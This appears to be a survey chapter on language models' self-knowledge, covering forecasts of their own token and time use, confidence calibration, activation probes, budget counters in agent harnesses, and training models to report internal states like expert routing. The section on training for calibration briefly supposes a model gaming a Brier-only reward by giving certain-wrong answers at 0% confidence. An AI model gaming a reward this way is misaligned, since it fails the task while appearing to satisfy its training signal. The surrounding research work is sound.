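Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, tested models' forecasts of their own token use on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with their code. Eight models worked on each problem four times. In separate sessions, the same models predicted how many tokens a full solution would take instead of writing one. They could explore the code and run its tests first, and their prompt included a worked example forecast.

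The highest correlation between predicted and actual token use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. All eight models underestimated their use, especially of input tokens. Spending more on a prediction did not reliably make it more accurate. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 predicted less accurately than Sonnet 4.5, even though their predictions cost more than twice as much as the task itself and Sonnet 4.5's cost about a third as much as the task.

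The example in the prompt might have anchored the models at a low number, so Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment without it for the two models that could still follow the instructions. The underestimates became worse, and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

A forecast might improve once the work is under way. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded complete runs by five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, web research, SWE-bench and managing a simulated warehouse. It then replayed each run up to a given turn, told the model how much it had used so far, and asked it either to give lower and upper bounds on how much more it would need or to declare the task impossible. Because the model was told its past use, the experiment tests forecasting, not whether a model can keep count by itself.

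Underestimates were more common than overestimates in all 20 combinations of model and setting. On successful runs in the puzzle, web research and SWE-bench, no model's range contained the true value more than 46.4% of the time. The estimates changed as the work went on but did not reliably become more accurate. On runs that would fail, models still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and most warnings came in the final fifth.

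The warnings were still useful, since stopping a run when the model declared it impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Models that solved more tasks were not much better at estimating their needs (r ≈ 0.35). Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge whether it could finish, raising its accuracy from 25.5% to about 90%, but even after further training, its estimated ranges contained the true value only 47% of the time.

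### How much of the error is unpredictability

A model with good self-knowledge can still make a bad forecast, because sampling makes it take different paths through the same task, and nobody can know in advance which one it will take. Bai and colleagues state that token use on one task can differ by up to 30 times between runs. The typical gap is smaller. On average, the largest of four runs used about twice as many tokens as the smallest.

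How far this limits a forecast depends on two variances. Let B be the variance between tasks in their average token use, and W the variance between runs of the same task. A perfect forecaster who knows every task's average but not the outcome of the sampling can reach a correlation of

r = √(B / (B + W/k))

where k is the number of runs that the researchers average before comparing. If runs of one task varied as much as the tasks themselves (W = B), the limit would be 0.71 for single runs and 0.89 for averages of four, which Bai and colleagues use for their token figures. To bring the limit down to 0.39 with four runs, W would have to be about 22 times as large as B. This is hard to believe when runs typically differ by a factor of two and the averages of the cheapest and most expensive problems are some 7 million tokens apart. Random variation between runs therefore explains only a small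 part of the weak correlation.

Some of the rest may arise because tasks can be harder than they look, not because the agent lacks self-knowledge. A bug report may look simple until the agent finds that the fault lies in another file, and a forecaster who knew the agent's habits completely could miss that too. Human experts' estimates of how long professional developers would need for each of the 500 problems correlated only modestly with the agents' token use (Kendall's rank correlation τ = 0.32). To isolate self-knowledge, an experimenter would have to test whether a model forecasts its own token use better than a second model forecasts it, as Binder and colleagues did for other kinds of behaviour.

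The consistent underestimates are better evidence of missing self-knowledge than individual misses, which can come from random variation or hidden difficulty. A forecaster who knew how many tokens such tasks usually take would guess too high about as often as too low. Models have stable habits that could inform these forecasts. On the same tasks, Kimi-K2 and Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5, and the models' ranking by token use was much the same on problems that all of them solved and on problems that none did. A company can learn these habits from its run records, but the models' own forecasts reflect them poorly.

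For short answers, however, most of the error in predicting length can be unavoidable. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer a set of school mathematics problems ten times each. An answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average, and even a perfect forecaster would make roughly that error. Guessing the same length for every problem gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A linear probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt had an error of 42.3 tokens, more than four fifths of which was therefore unavoidable.

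### Why time comes out too long and tokens too few

These two tendencies are compatible, even though more tokens take more time, because a forecast in seconds also depends on an assumed speed. If an agent expects to use half the tokens it will actually use, and assumes that each takes six times as long as it does, its forecast will be three times the actual time. It is unknown whether models make both errors, because Garikaparthi's models and the agents in AgentTime forecast time, those of Bai and colleagues forecast tokens, and the tasks differed.

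Garikaparthi attributes the overestimates to models having learned from their training data how long tasks take people. Two results fit this explanation. When GPT-5's reasoning effort rose from minimal to high, its median overestimate fell from 7.78 to 3.78 times, apparently because the runs became longer and so closer to human durations. After GPT-5 learned how far off it was on one task, its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times on five earlier tasks to 2.3 times on five new ones, though the new tasks may have been easier to judge.

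Models estimate shorter times for themselves than for people, so they don't just repeat human durations. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that the earlier Fable 5 estimated about four times as long for a skilled professional as for itself, and Sol about three times as long. For rebuilding one large program, Fable 5 estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person. Models seem more likely to start from human durations and shorten them by too little, but this is conjecture. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko mention timestamped tool calls in the training data and assumptions about generation speed as other possible sources, and their experiments cannot distinguish between them.

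The tendency also has exceptions. The open models Garikaparthi tested mostly gave estimates that were too low, and GPT-4o's forecasts were too short for three of its four ten-minute tasks. Turning on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode lowered its median ratio from 0.78 to 0.59, which Garikaparthi attributes to the model leaving out the time its reasoning takes. That can only be part of the explanation, because thinking multiplied the output by at least three, and with unchanged estimates the ratio would have fallen to about 0.26 or less. The estimates must also have risen, but by a smaller factor than the actual time.

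For tokens, part of the underestimate may come from the way agents accumulate input. In every round, the harness sends the model the whole conversation so far, and each copy counts as input. If every round adds a tokens, the total input after n rounds is

a + 2a + … + na = a · n(n + 1)/2

If each round adds 5,000 tokens and the model rereads everything so far, 20 rounds use about 1.05 million input tokens and 40 rounds use 4.1 million. An agent that predicts half the rounds it will need therefore predicts about a quarter of the input tokens. This would explain why models underestimate input more than output, and why Bai and colleagues found that forecasts hardly rose as the true numbers grew into the millions.

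Accumulation cannot be the whole explanation, because Lin and colleagues counted only new tokens in their puzzle and web research settings, and the models still underestimated them. Models may be estimating the tokens needed for a plan that works, which would include reading the relevant file, fixing the bug and running the tests, but not failed attempts. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that agents in high-token runs often reopen and re-edit files they have already worked on, since such repeated work is hard to predict. People also tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, a mistake known as the planning fallacy. The agents in AgentTime instead overestimated their time, possibly because they assumed a working speed so slow that it more than offset the repeated work they left out.

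### Remaining length in the activations

A model's activations may contain more information about the length of its answer than its stated estimates do. Merzouk and colleagues trained linear probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using seven sets of prompts. A probe could predict the length of the answer from activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On ordinary questions, its average error was 57% to 88% of the error from always guessing the median length.

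Part of this information is in the wording of the question. On the mathematics problems, a simple model given only the prompt's length and word frequencies achieved about half of the probe's improvement over a constant guess. The other half may reflect how the language model is going to answer, or features of the text that word counts miss.

A second type of probe estimated the number of tokens left at every position in the answer. If the first probe had captured everything, subtracting one from its forecast for each token written would work just as well. The second probe beat this countdown by more than a token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, so the activations do gain information about length as the model writes. In Qwen3-4B, the estimate jumped by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", which often marks the point where it backtracks in its reasoning. At comparable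 positions without that word, the estimate fell by about one. The jump could mean that the model now has more work ahead, but the probe may just be responding to the word "Wait", a possibility Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge they have not ruled out.

There is also some evidence that activations contain information about progress through longer reasoning. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used probes to predict which tenth of its reasoning a model had reached. The probes detected a signal, but it was weaker on longer texts, where a forecast would be most useful. *ThinkEdit* (2025) describes a method for finding directions in the activations that control how long a model reasons. Merzouk and colleagues also lengthened and shortened Llama 3.1 8B's answers by adding their probe's direction to its activations, so this direction influences length as well as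 predicting it.

Spoken forecasts can be compared with the probes only roughly. After the best linear correction, a forecast with a correlation of r has a root-mean-square error √(1 − r²) times that of a constant guess. For the best result of Bai and colleagues, r = 0.39, this is 92%, which is worse than the 57% to 88% for the probes. But the probes' figures use average absolute error instead. The probes also predicted the length of answers of a few hundred tokens from small models, while the spoken forecasts were for agents that used up to millions of tokens. The probes had many labelled answers to learn from, whereas the agents had at most one example. When probes trained on one set of ordinary questions were tested on another set of prompts, they beat the constant guess in 29 of 44 tests.

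A fairer test would ask the same model for a numerical estimate of its answer's length at the point where the probe reads its activations, and compare the model's estimate and the probe's with the actual length. The experimenter could then add the length direction to the activations without changing the prompt. If the answers became longer but the model's estimates did not increase, the model would have information about its answer's length that it did not use in its estimates.

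## Confidence and calibration

A model asked where Charles Babbage was born may answer "London" and add that it is 90% sure. "Confidence" can refer to three quantities here, and nothing in the architecture forces them to agree. The token probability is the probability the network gave "London" as its next token. The chance of being correct is how often such answers are right, which people can measure only by checking many of them. The stated confidence is the "90%", which the model generated as text like the rest of its answer.

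### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct, so that it is right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bands by stated confidence and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |c_b − a_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in band b, n is the total, c_b is the average stated confidence in the band and a_b is the share of correct answers.

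Suppose a model gives ten answers with 80% confidence and gets seven right, and gives another ten with 60% confidence and gets four right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.15. If the model had got eight and six right, the ECE would have been 0.

A low ECE doesn't make the confidence statements useful. This model got 11 of 20 answers right, so it could have had an ECE of 0 by saying "55%" every time, but a user could not then have told its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC measures how well the stated confidence separates the two, and it is 0.65 for the original statements and 0.5 for the constant 55%. The Brier score reflects both calibration and this separation. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer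 and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The original statements score 0.25 and the constant 55% scores 0.2475, almost the same, because the overconfidence of the original statements cancels out the benefit of their ranking.

### Calibrated without a reading

Suppose the first ten questions were about geography and the other ten about chemistry, and the model usually gets 80% of geography questions and 60% of chemistry questions right. A model that has learned these two rates can be calibrated by stating them, without using any information about how it processed each question. With finer categories, such as obscure names or long calculations, it could also rank its answers well.

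Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether models' confidence reflects more than this kind of general knowledge. They asked 20 models, yes or no, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the answers largely followed a single scale of difficulty shared by all the models. The models differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no.

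A shared scale does not prove much by itself, because similar questions are hard for models trained on similar text, and each model could still be reading its own uncertainty. Moran and Whiting therefore looked at questions where one model predicted it would succeed and another predicted it would fail. If the predictions reflected each model's own abilities, the model that predicted success should have done better. This advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for some models being better overall. It appeared to persist in mathematics only because reasoning models had started to solve the problem when asked whether they could.

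The test may have missed small differences, since a yes-or-no answer is a coarse measure. In Ferrara's experiment on altered activations, for example, a model's stated confidence shifted while its yes-or-no answer stayed the same. Moran and Whiting also found that a simple classifier beat the models' own yes-or-no answers on three of the six benchmarks. The classifier was given surface features of the text in which the models reasoned about their confidence, so that text contained evidence the models did not use in their final answers.

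### Doubt about words and doubt about facts

Even a model that could read its output distribution exactly could not determine from it how likely its answer was to be correct, because the distribution combines uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about wording. Suppose a model is asked where someone was born and is equally likely to write "London", "In London", "He was born in London" or "London, England". The entropy over these four answers is 2 bits, although they all give the same birthplace. If the model were instead equally likely to write "London" or "Cambridge", the entropy would be only 1 bit, although the model would be uncertain about the birthplace itself.

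*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that token probabilities could be well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, where an answer has only one short form. Much of the later research has studied stated confidence instead, partly because companies often do not give customers token probabilities.

For open questions, researchers can use semantic entropy. They sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten answers mean London and three mean Cambridge, the entropy is 0.88 bits, regardless of how the model phrased them. This measures consistency, so a model that repeats the same misconception ten times scores 0.

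Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, compared semantic entropy with stated confidence on 270 questions, using a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. They controlled how long the model reasoned before answering, and added "Wait," whenever it stopped too early. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Method | Tokens per question | Facts | Mathematics | All questions |
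|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Stated confidence, short reasoning | 223 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy of ten answers | 218 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

With much longer reasoning, stated confidence also reached 0.88. On factual questions, short reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53%, so the improvement in confidence did not come from better answers. A second model that saw only the reasoning could reconstruct nearly the same confidence. This suggests that the model was summarizing the alternatives it had written down, which requires no privileged access to its own processing.

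Podolak and Verma go further and conclude that the model has no hidden measure of uncertainty to read from. Their figure of 0.66 for facts without reasoning counts against this because it is clearly better than chance. The comparison with semantic entropy is also inexact because the two methods judged different answers. The most frequent of the ten sampled answers was right 37% of the time, compared with 55% for answers after short reasoning.

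The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* cites a study in which long reasoning improved models' answers but made their self-assessments less accurate.

### How a model arrives at the number

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces the computation inside Gemma 3 27B, mainly on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break and instructions that ended with a colon, after which the model had to state its confidence. The researchers wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence at the colon or earlier.

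Researchers found that much of the computation behind a confidence rating happens at the line break, before the model has read the request for one. Adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction to the activations there changed the rating. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25, whereas at the colon it peaked in layers 30 to 35. The researchers also copied the line break's activations from a question where the model had low confidence into one where it had high confidence. The model's stated confidence fell, though the question and answer were unchanged.

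Blocking attention confirmed that the model evaluates the answer just after it ends, stores the result in its activations, and looks it up later. When the colon could not attend to the question or the answer, only about 10% of the ratings changed, no more than in a control. With a short prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings. Blocking it from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, with the strongest effect in earlier layers.

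This stored evaluation is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer, which produce its first token, had no effect on stated confidence. Yet the average token probability was slightly better than stated confidence at detecting right answers (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71).

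These results show that stated confidence can depend on an internal state, which Podolak and Verma had doubted, but not that this state records how the model produced its answer. Kumaran and colleagues supplied the answer in the prompt, so the model was judging whether an answer fits a question, and its activations would have been the same whoever had written the answer.

That judgement can miss information held elsewhere in the activations. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three model families of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe could predict how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts (r = 0.80). A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence, but the two probes used nearly perpendicular directions in the activations (cosine similarity stayed below 0.04).

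Perpendicular probes can still give correlated predictions, because activations vary together. A simpler comparison, of average activations on high- and low-scoring questions, gave a similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same response. Miao and Ungar used these findings to build a two-step correction, in which a probe estimates accuracy and a second run then pushes the stated confidence towards that estimate. The correction improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

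*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for the parts of a network that inflate its confidence. In two 3-billion-parameter models, these were mostly in the middle and later layers. Adjusting ten of them lowered Qwen2.5-3B's ECE on one set of factual questions from 0.492 to 0.111. In Llama 3.2 3B, one intervention lowered the ECE from 0.570 to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. A milder intervention had a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146. The stronger intervention may have made the model's confidence more uniform, like the constant 55% above.

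### Acting on confidence without stating it

A model might be able to detect its own uncertainty but be bad at expressing it as a number. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore borrows a method from research on animals, which can skip a question but cannot give a percentage. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a teammate's results on earlier questions, then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score. A model that can detect its uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong.

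Ackerman tested 17 models on four sets of science and factual questions. He first recorded how each model answered without a teammate, then calculated how strongly its decisions in the game correlated with that record, controlling for visible cues such as topic, question length and human ratings of difficulty. The correlation with whether the model had been right was never higher than 0.3, while the correlation with the entropy of its earlier answer reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Entropy is the more sensitive test here because a model can act sensibly on its uncertainty and still be wrong.

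The visible cues often influenced decisions at least as strongly, and nearly 30% of those with a significant effect pushed decisions in the wrong direction. For example, several models were more likely to hand over factual questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than its better member alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets. A preference for answering also interfered with delegation, especially in OpenAI's models, some of which rarely gave up a question even to a teammate with a perfect record.

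In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong and has to give a different one without seeing the first. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have answered. Ackerman subtracted a baseline, the rate at which models changed their answers when told only that the first one had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. The models that did well in this game were not the same ones that did well in the Delegate Game.

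Both games give modest evidence that models use something internal. Ackerman cannot rule out that some models learned in training which types of question they get wrong and relied on this knowledge in the Delegate Game.

### What "I am 90% sure" is worth

Published calibration figures depend heavily on the questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, 0.103 each, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

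Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question in that test. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very difficult questions, the same model had a calibration error of 46%, according to Scale AI's figures from February 2026. It got 34% of the answers right, so most of that error must be overconfidence.

Newer models also vary in how well calibrated they are. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in answers that were right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated unless the evidence was buried.

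The gap between confidence and accuracy can be far larger on harder work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate on the 87 valid ones was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%), which gives an ECE of 0.513. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, since a model that picks problems by its own estimates will tend to pick those it overestimates. The estimates still helped distinguish the conjectures it settled from those it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70, although nine successes are too few to measure this ability precisely.

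Users can rely more on comparisons between a model's confidence scores than on any single score. An answer at 90% is probably more likely to be right than one at 60% from the same model on similar questions. To know how often answers at 90% are right, users need a record of the model's past accuracy at that score. They can then correct the score, for example by reading GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% as 82%. The correction holds only while the topic, prompt and model stay the same.

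Topic also affects how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, tested 33 models on 1,500 exam questions. The ranking was best in applied and professional subjects, with an average AUROC of 0.750, and worst in formal reasoning, with 0.655. Difficulty doesn't explain this in any simple way, because the models got the fewest answers right in the applied subjects.

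A company that measures calibration with one form of question cannot assume that the result carries over to another. Twenty of the models had also taken a separate test that asked them, after each answer, whether to keep it or withdraw it. How well a model did on that test had no correlation with how well its percentages worked on the exam questions. The two tests also used different questions, so the form of the question is not the only possible cause.

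Miao and Ungar note that post-training, the stage that turns a network into an assistant, tends to push stated confidence towards the top of the scale. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), assistant models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. But newer versions can improve. Cacioli compared Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 on questions the older model had got wrong with high confidence. Where Opus 4.5 was still wrong, average confidence fell from 89.1% to 81.2%. Gemma 4 31B improved on Gemma 3 27B mostly by getting 82.6% of such questions right, and it stayed about as confident in its remaining errors.

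### Training for calibration

Developers can train a model to state calibrated numbers by penalising it with the Brier score. If an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model states c, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's stated confidence c affects only the first term, which is smallest at c = p. With p = 0.6, stating 60% gives an average penalty of 0.24, and stating 90% gives 0.33. A rule that rewards honest probabilities like this is called a proper scoring rule. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses such a rule to fine-tune models.

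If this penalty were the only training signal in reinforcement learning, a model could avoid it entirely by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2026) therefore adds a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The expected reward is then p² − (c − p)², so the model gains both from being right more often and from stating the true probability.

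This kind of training rewards a model for stating the right confidence, however it arrives at it. The model may learn to use its internal state, or only to recognise which questions it usually gets wrong. The training can also fail. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how well its own sampled answers agreed. The preregistered version failed, and only a later variant worked.

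All of these methods depend on someone being able to check the answer. An answer key still works after a training step changes the model, so developers can keep scoring new answers and confidence statements against it. Ordinary training has no such key for statements about processing load, and logged values of internal quantities such as entropy go out of date as soon as the weights change.

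## Giving a model readings of its own state

A harness can write the number of tokens used, the time and the remaining budget into a model's context, and the model needs no training to read them. Internal quantities such as entropy and expert routing are harder to supply because serving software rarely keeps them. Some researchers therefore train models to report these quantities, while others have the network output a reading alongside each token for the harness to use.

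### Counters in the context

Anthropic returns token counts to the developer's program with every response. To give the model a count too, developers can use the feature described in Anthropic's *Task budgets*. They set a token budget for a whole task, including the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and output, and the model sees a running countdown as it works. In an example from a newer version of the document, Claude Opus 5.5 gets 64,000 tokens to review a codebase and propose a plan for restructuring it. A separate effort setting controls how thoroughly the model reasons at each step.

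A harness can also write its own countdown. Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown*, which documents a small program for running agents, shows a line that the program puts before every user message. The sample line shows 18,420 of 64,000 tokens and $0.42 of $1.50 remaining. Without this line, an agent might start on another file just before the program stops it.

Such a counter is exact when the harness writes it but goes out of date as the model generates text. An agent that reasons for 10,000 tokens between updates has to estimate its token use in the meantime.

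*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether counters improve agents' work by giving agents hard questions to research on the web. The agents could run searches and open pages, up to 100 times each. The researchers limited tool calls instead of tokens, partly because it is hard to set a sensible token budget for such tasks in advance. Their Budget Tracker first gave the agent a short guide to using its tools at different budget levels. After every tool response, it reported how many calls the agent had made and how many were left.

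The tracker raised accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Some of these gains were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Without the tracker, Gemini 2.5 Pro made only about 14 searches per question on BrowseComp, the largest set, and answered 12.6% correctly. It often stopped with most of its budget unused because it concluded that it had the answer or was stuck. With the tracker, it scored 14.6%. On a small budget of ten calls per tool, Gemini scored 12.8% with the tracker and 10.3% without it.

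The effect was much larger in programming, where agents came close to their limit. On the 500 bug reports of SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash Preview could make up to 50 tool calls per problem. It solved 36.8% without the tracker and 55.4% with it, using about 46 calls on average in both cases. Without the tracker, many runs probably reached the limit before the agent finished its repair. An agent that sees the limit approaching can complete a simpler fix in time. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit to 70 calls, the gain shrank to 7 percentage points.

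These comparisons introduce the guide and the counter together, so some of the improvement may come from the guide's advice. A harness can also use a budget in ways that don't depend on the model seeing it. Liu and colleagues built a larger system, BATS, that plans, checks answers and starts new attempts until the budget runs out. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BrowseComp to 24.6%. When they made it stop at the first answer that passed its own check, it scored 18.7%, so more than half of its advantage over the simple tracker came from further attempts.

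A counter shows a model how much it has used so far, but planning also requires an estimate of how much more it will use. In the BAGEN experiments, models received figures for their past use and still forecast their remaining use badly.

### Timestamps that models ignore

To judge whether earlier information is still valid, an agent needs to know how much time has passed. If a user asks again about a share price the agent looked up three seconds ago, the agent can repeat the figure, but after three hours it should look up the price again.

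Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this with 1,864 conversations, each in three versions with different gaps before the last question. At least five people judged every version. The researchers kept 3,016 versions for which people clearly preferred either a new tool call or a direct answer, and scored models by

score = ½ (A + B)

where A is the share of cases needing a new call in which the model made one, and B is the share of the other cases in which it answered directly. A model that always calls the tool has A = 1 and B = 0 and scores 50%, the same as for guessing.

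The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp at the start of every message. The timestamps led most models to call tools more often, even when people thought the old information was good enough.

When the harness also stated the elapsed time, as in "2 minutes passed", most models did no better and the rest improved by at most 4 points, so their difficulty was not in working out the gap between two timestamps. Many seem to have ignored the time information. Six Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning, and fewer than 4% of those texts contained a timestamp. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was similar, so they may have treated the number of turns as a sign that information was old.

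A general reminder about elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training on people's preferences produced large gains in five models of up to 8 billion parameters, including on tasks of kinds not in the training data. Cheng and colleagues give the size of these gains only in a chart.

The models in this test are old, and newer ones may do better. In AgentTime, GPT-6 Astra worked for close to the requested time when it could check a clock, and removing time cues made agents worse at recalling how long a task had taken. But those instructions and questions were about time, whereas in the conversations of Cheng and colleagues the user never mentions time, and the agent has to recognise by itself that it matters.

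A model can also receive elapsed time as a hidden numerical input instead of visible text. *ChronoState* (2026) proposes adding such an input to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. This gives the network a reading of elapsed time that it otherwise lacks, but the system still has to learn when that reading should change its decision.

### Training a model to report its internal states

Proprioception lets people know where their limbs are without looking. Receptors in the muscles measure length and stretch, and anyone can compare where a person senses their arm to be with where it actually is. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping tries to give models a comparable sense of their own computation. He prefers this goal to introspection because an observer can check the model's reports.

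Geiping sets three criteria for such a sense:

- The reported state exists independently of the report, and someone with full access to the computation can verify it.
- The generated text does not show the state directly, although someone might infer it with enough computation.
- When the state changes naturally, the report changes too, even if the text stays the same.

These criteria do not restrict how the information reaches the report. A simple circuit that turns a state into a word would meet them, so Geiping's claim does not depend on the second-order computation that Singh and colleagues require for introspection.

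Geiping trained models to answer twelve types of question about a token earlier in the conversation. Four are about expert routing, such as which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". Four are about the output distribution at that token, including its entropy and the probability of the token that actually followed. The other four are about logit lens results at intermediate layers, such as the layer from which the model's top prediction stayed the same.

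### Labels from the current forward pass

As training altered the models' weights, the correct answers to most question types changed considerably, so Geiping stored no answers in advance. In the first stage of training, the program gives the model an ordinary prompt, a question about one of the prompt's tokens and a prewritten reply. While the model processes this text, the program records, for example, that the router in layer 17 chose expert 14 for "cat". It then adjusts the weights to make "14" more likely at the point where the reply gives the number. Both steps use the same forward pass, so the recorded answer describes the network as it is at that moment.

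This is more complicated for models that write an expert's number as several tokens. To learn the second digit, the model needs the first digit in its input, but the number isn't available until the pass has run. The program therefore runs the text twice, first with placeholders to find the number and then with the number filled in. Both versions have the same length, which keeps rounding differences small.

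A model could also lower its error by learning that layer 17 usually sends "cat" to expert 14, without reading its own state. To discourage this, the program keeps a lookup table of the most frequent answer for each combination of token, layer and question. When the table gives the right answer, the example counts only a tenth as much. The training objective also penalises the model for drifting from its original outputs, to protect its other abilities.

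After the first stage, a model can complete a prewritten reply but cannot answer questions about its states in free conversation. In the second stage, the model generates the conversations itself. It answers an ordinary prompt, receives a question about a token in that prompt or in its own answer, and replies. The program runs the whole conversation through the copy of the model being trained, takes the correct answer from that run, and corrects only the part of the reply that contains the answer. It then updates the copy that generates the conversations to the same weights.

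### What the models learned to report

Geiping's main test model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, has 32 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses four per token. He trained separate versions on routing, output and logit-lens questions. The table gives their accuracy in free conversation after both stages, counting only exact answers.

| Question | Random guess | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
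| Highest-ranked expert | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| Expert at a given rank | 3.1% | 8.6% | 26.5% |
| Leading expert's share of the routing weight | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| Nearest token with the same top expert | under 0.01% | 19.8% | 35.7% |
| Next token at a given rank | under 0.01% | 9.1% | 38.2% |
| Top prediction that did not follow | under 0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| Probability of the token that followed | 1.0% | 26.3% | 36.1% |
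| Entropy of the output distribution | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| Intermediate layer: token at a given rank | under 0.01% | 2.3% | 13.9% |
| Intermediate layer: probability of the token that followed | 1.0% | 76.5% | 78.1% |
| Intermediate layer: entropy | 5.6% | 18.8% | 24.5% |
| Layer from which the top prediction stayed the same | 4.2% | 40.2% | 42.1% |

The model learned to answer most question types to some extent. After training, it named the right value for entropy more than half the time, and entropy is the clearest example of a processing statistic that an untrained model could not be expected to report. A version trained only to name the highest-ranked expert reached 70.5% accuracy. Geiping considers the share of routing weight unlearnable in this setup.

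Some scores look better than they are because simple baselines do almost as well. The model was right 78.1% of the time about probabilities in an intermediate layer, but always giving the same answer would have scored 76.1%. It also did little better than the lookup table at naming the layer where its prediction settled.

Even the 62.8% for the top expert needs a stronger comparison before it counts as evidence of privileged access. The lookup table uses only the token, but the surrounding text also affects routing. A second model trained to predict the first model's experts from the full text might do much better than 19.0%. Geiping also reports results for a harder set of questions whose answers the lookup table does not predict. On these, accuracy for the top expert fell to 44.7%, still far above the 3.1% expected from guessing.

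Versions of Qwen3.6, GLM-4.7 and OLMoE also learned to report routing, even though Qwen3.6 has 256 experts per layer. Their accuracies appear only in charts. The charts also show that the ability carried over to conversations with more turns than those in training, and to questions about the model's earlier routing reports.

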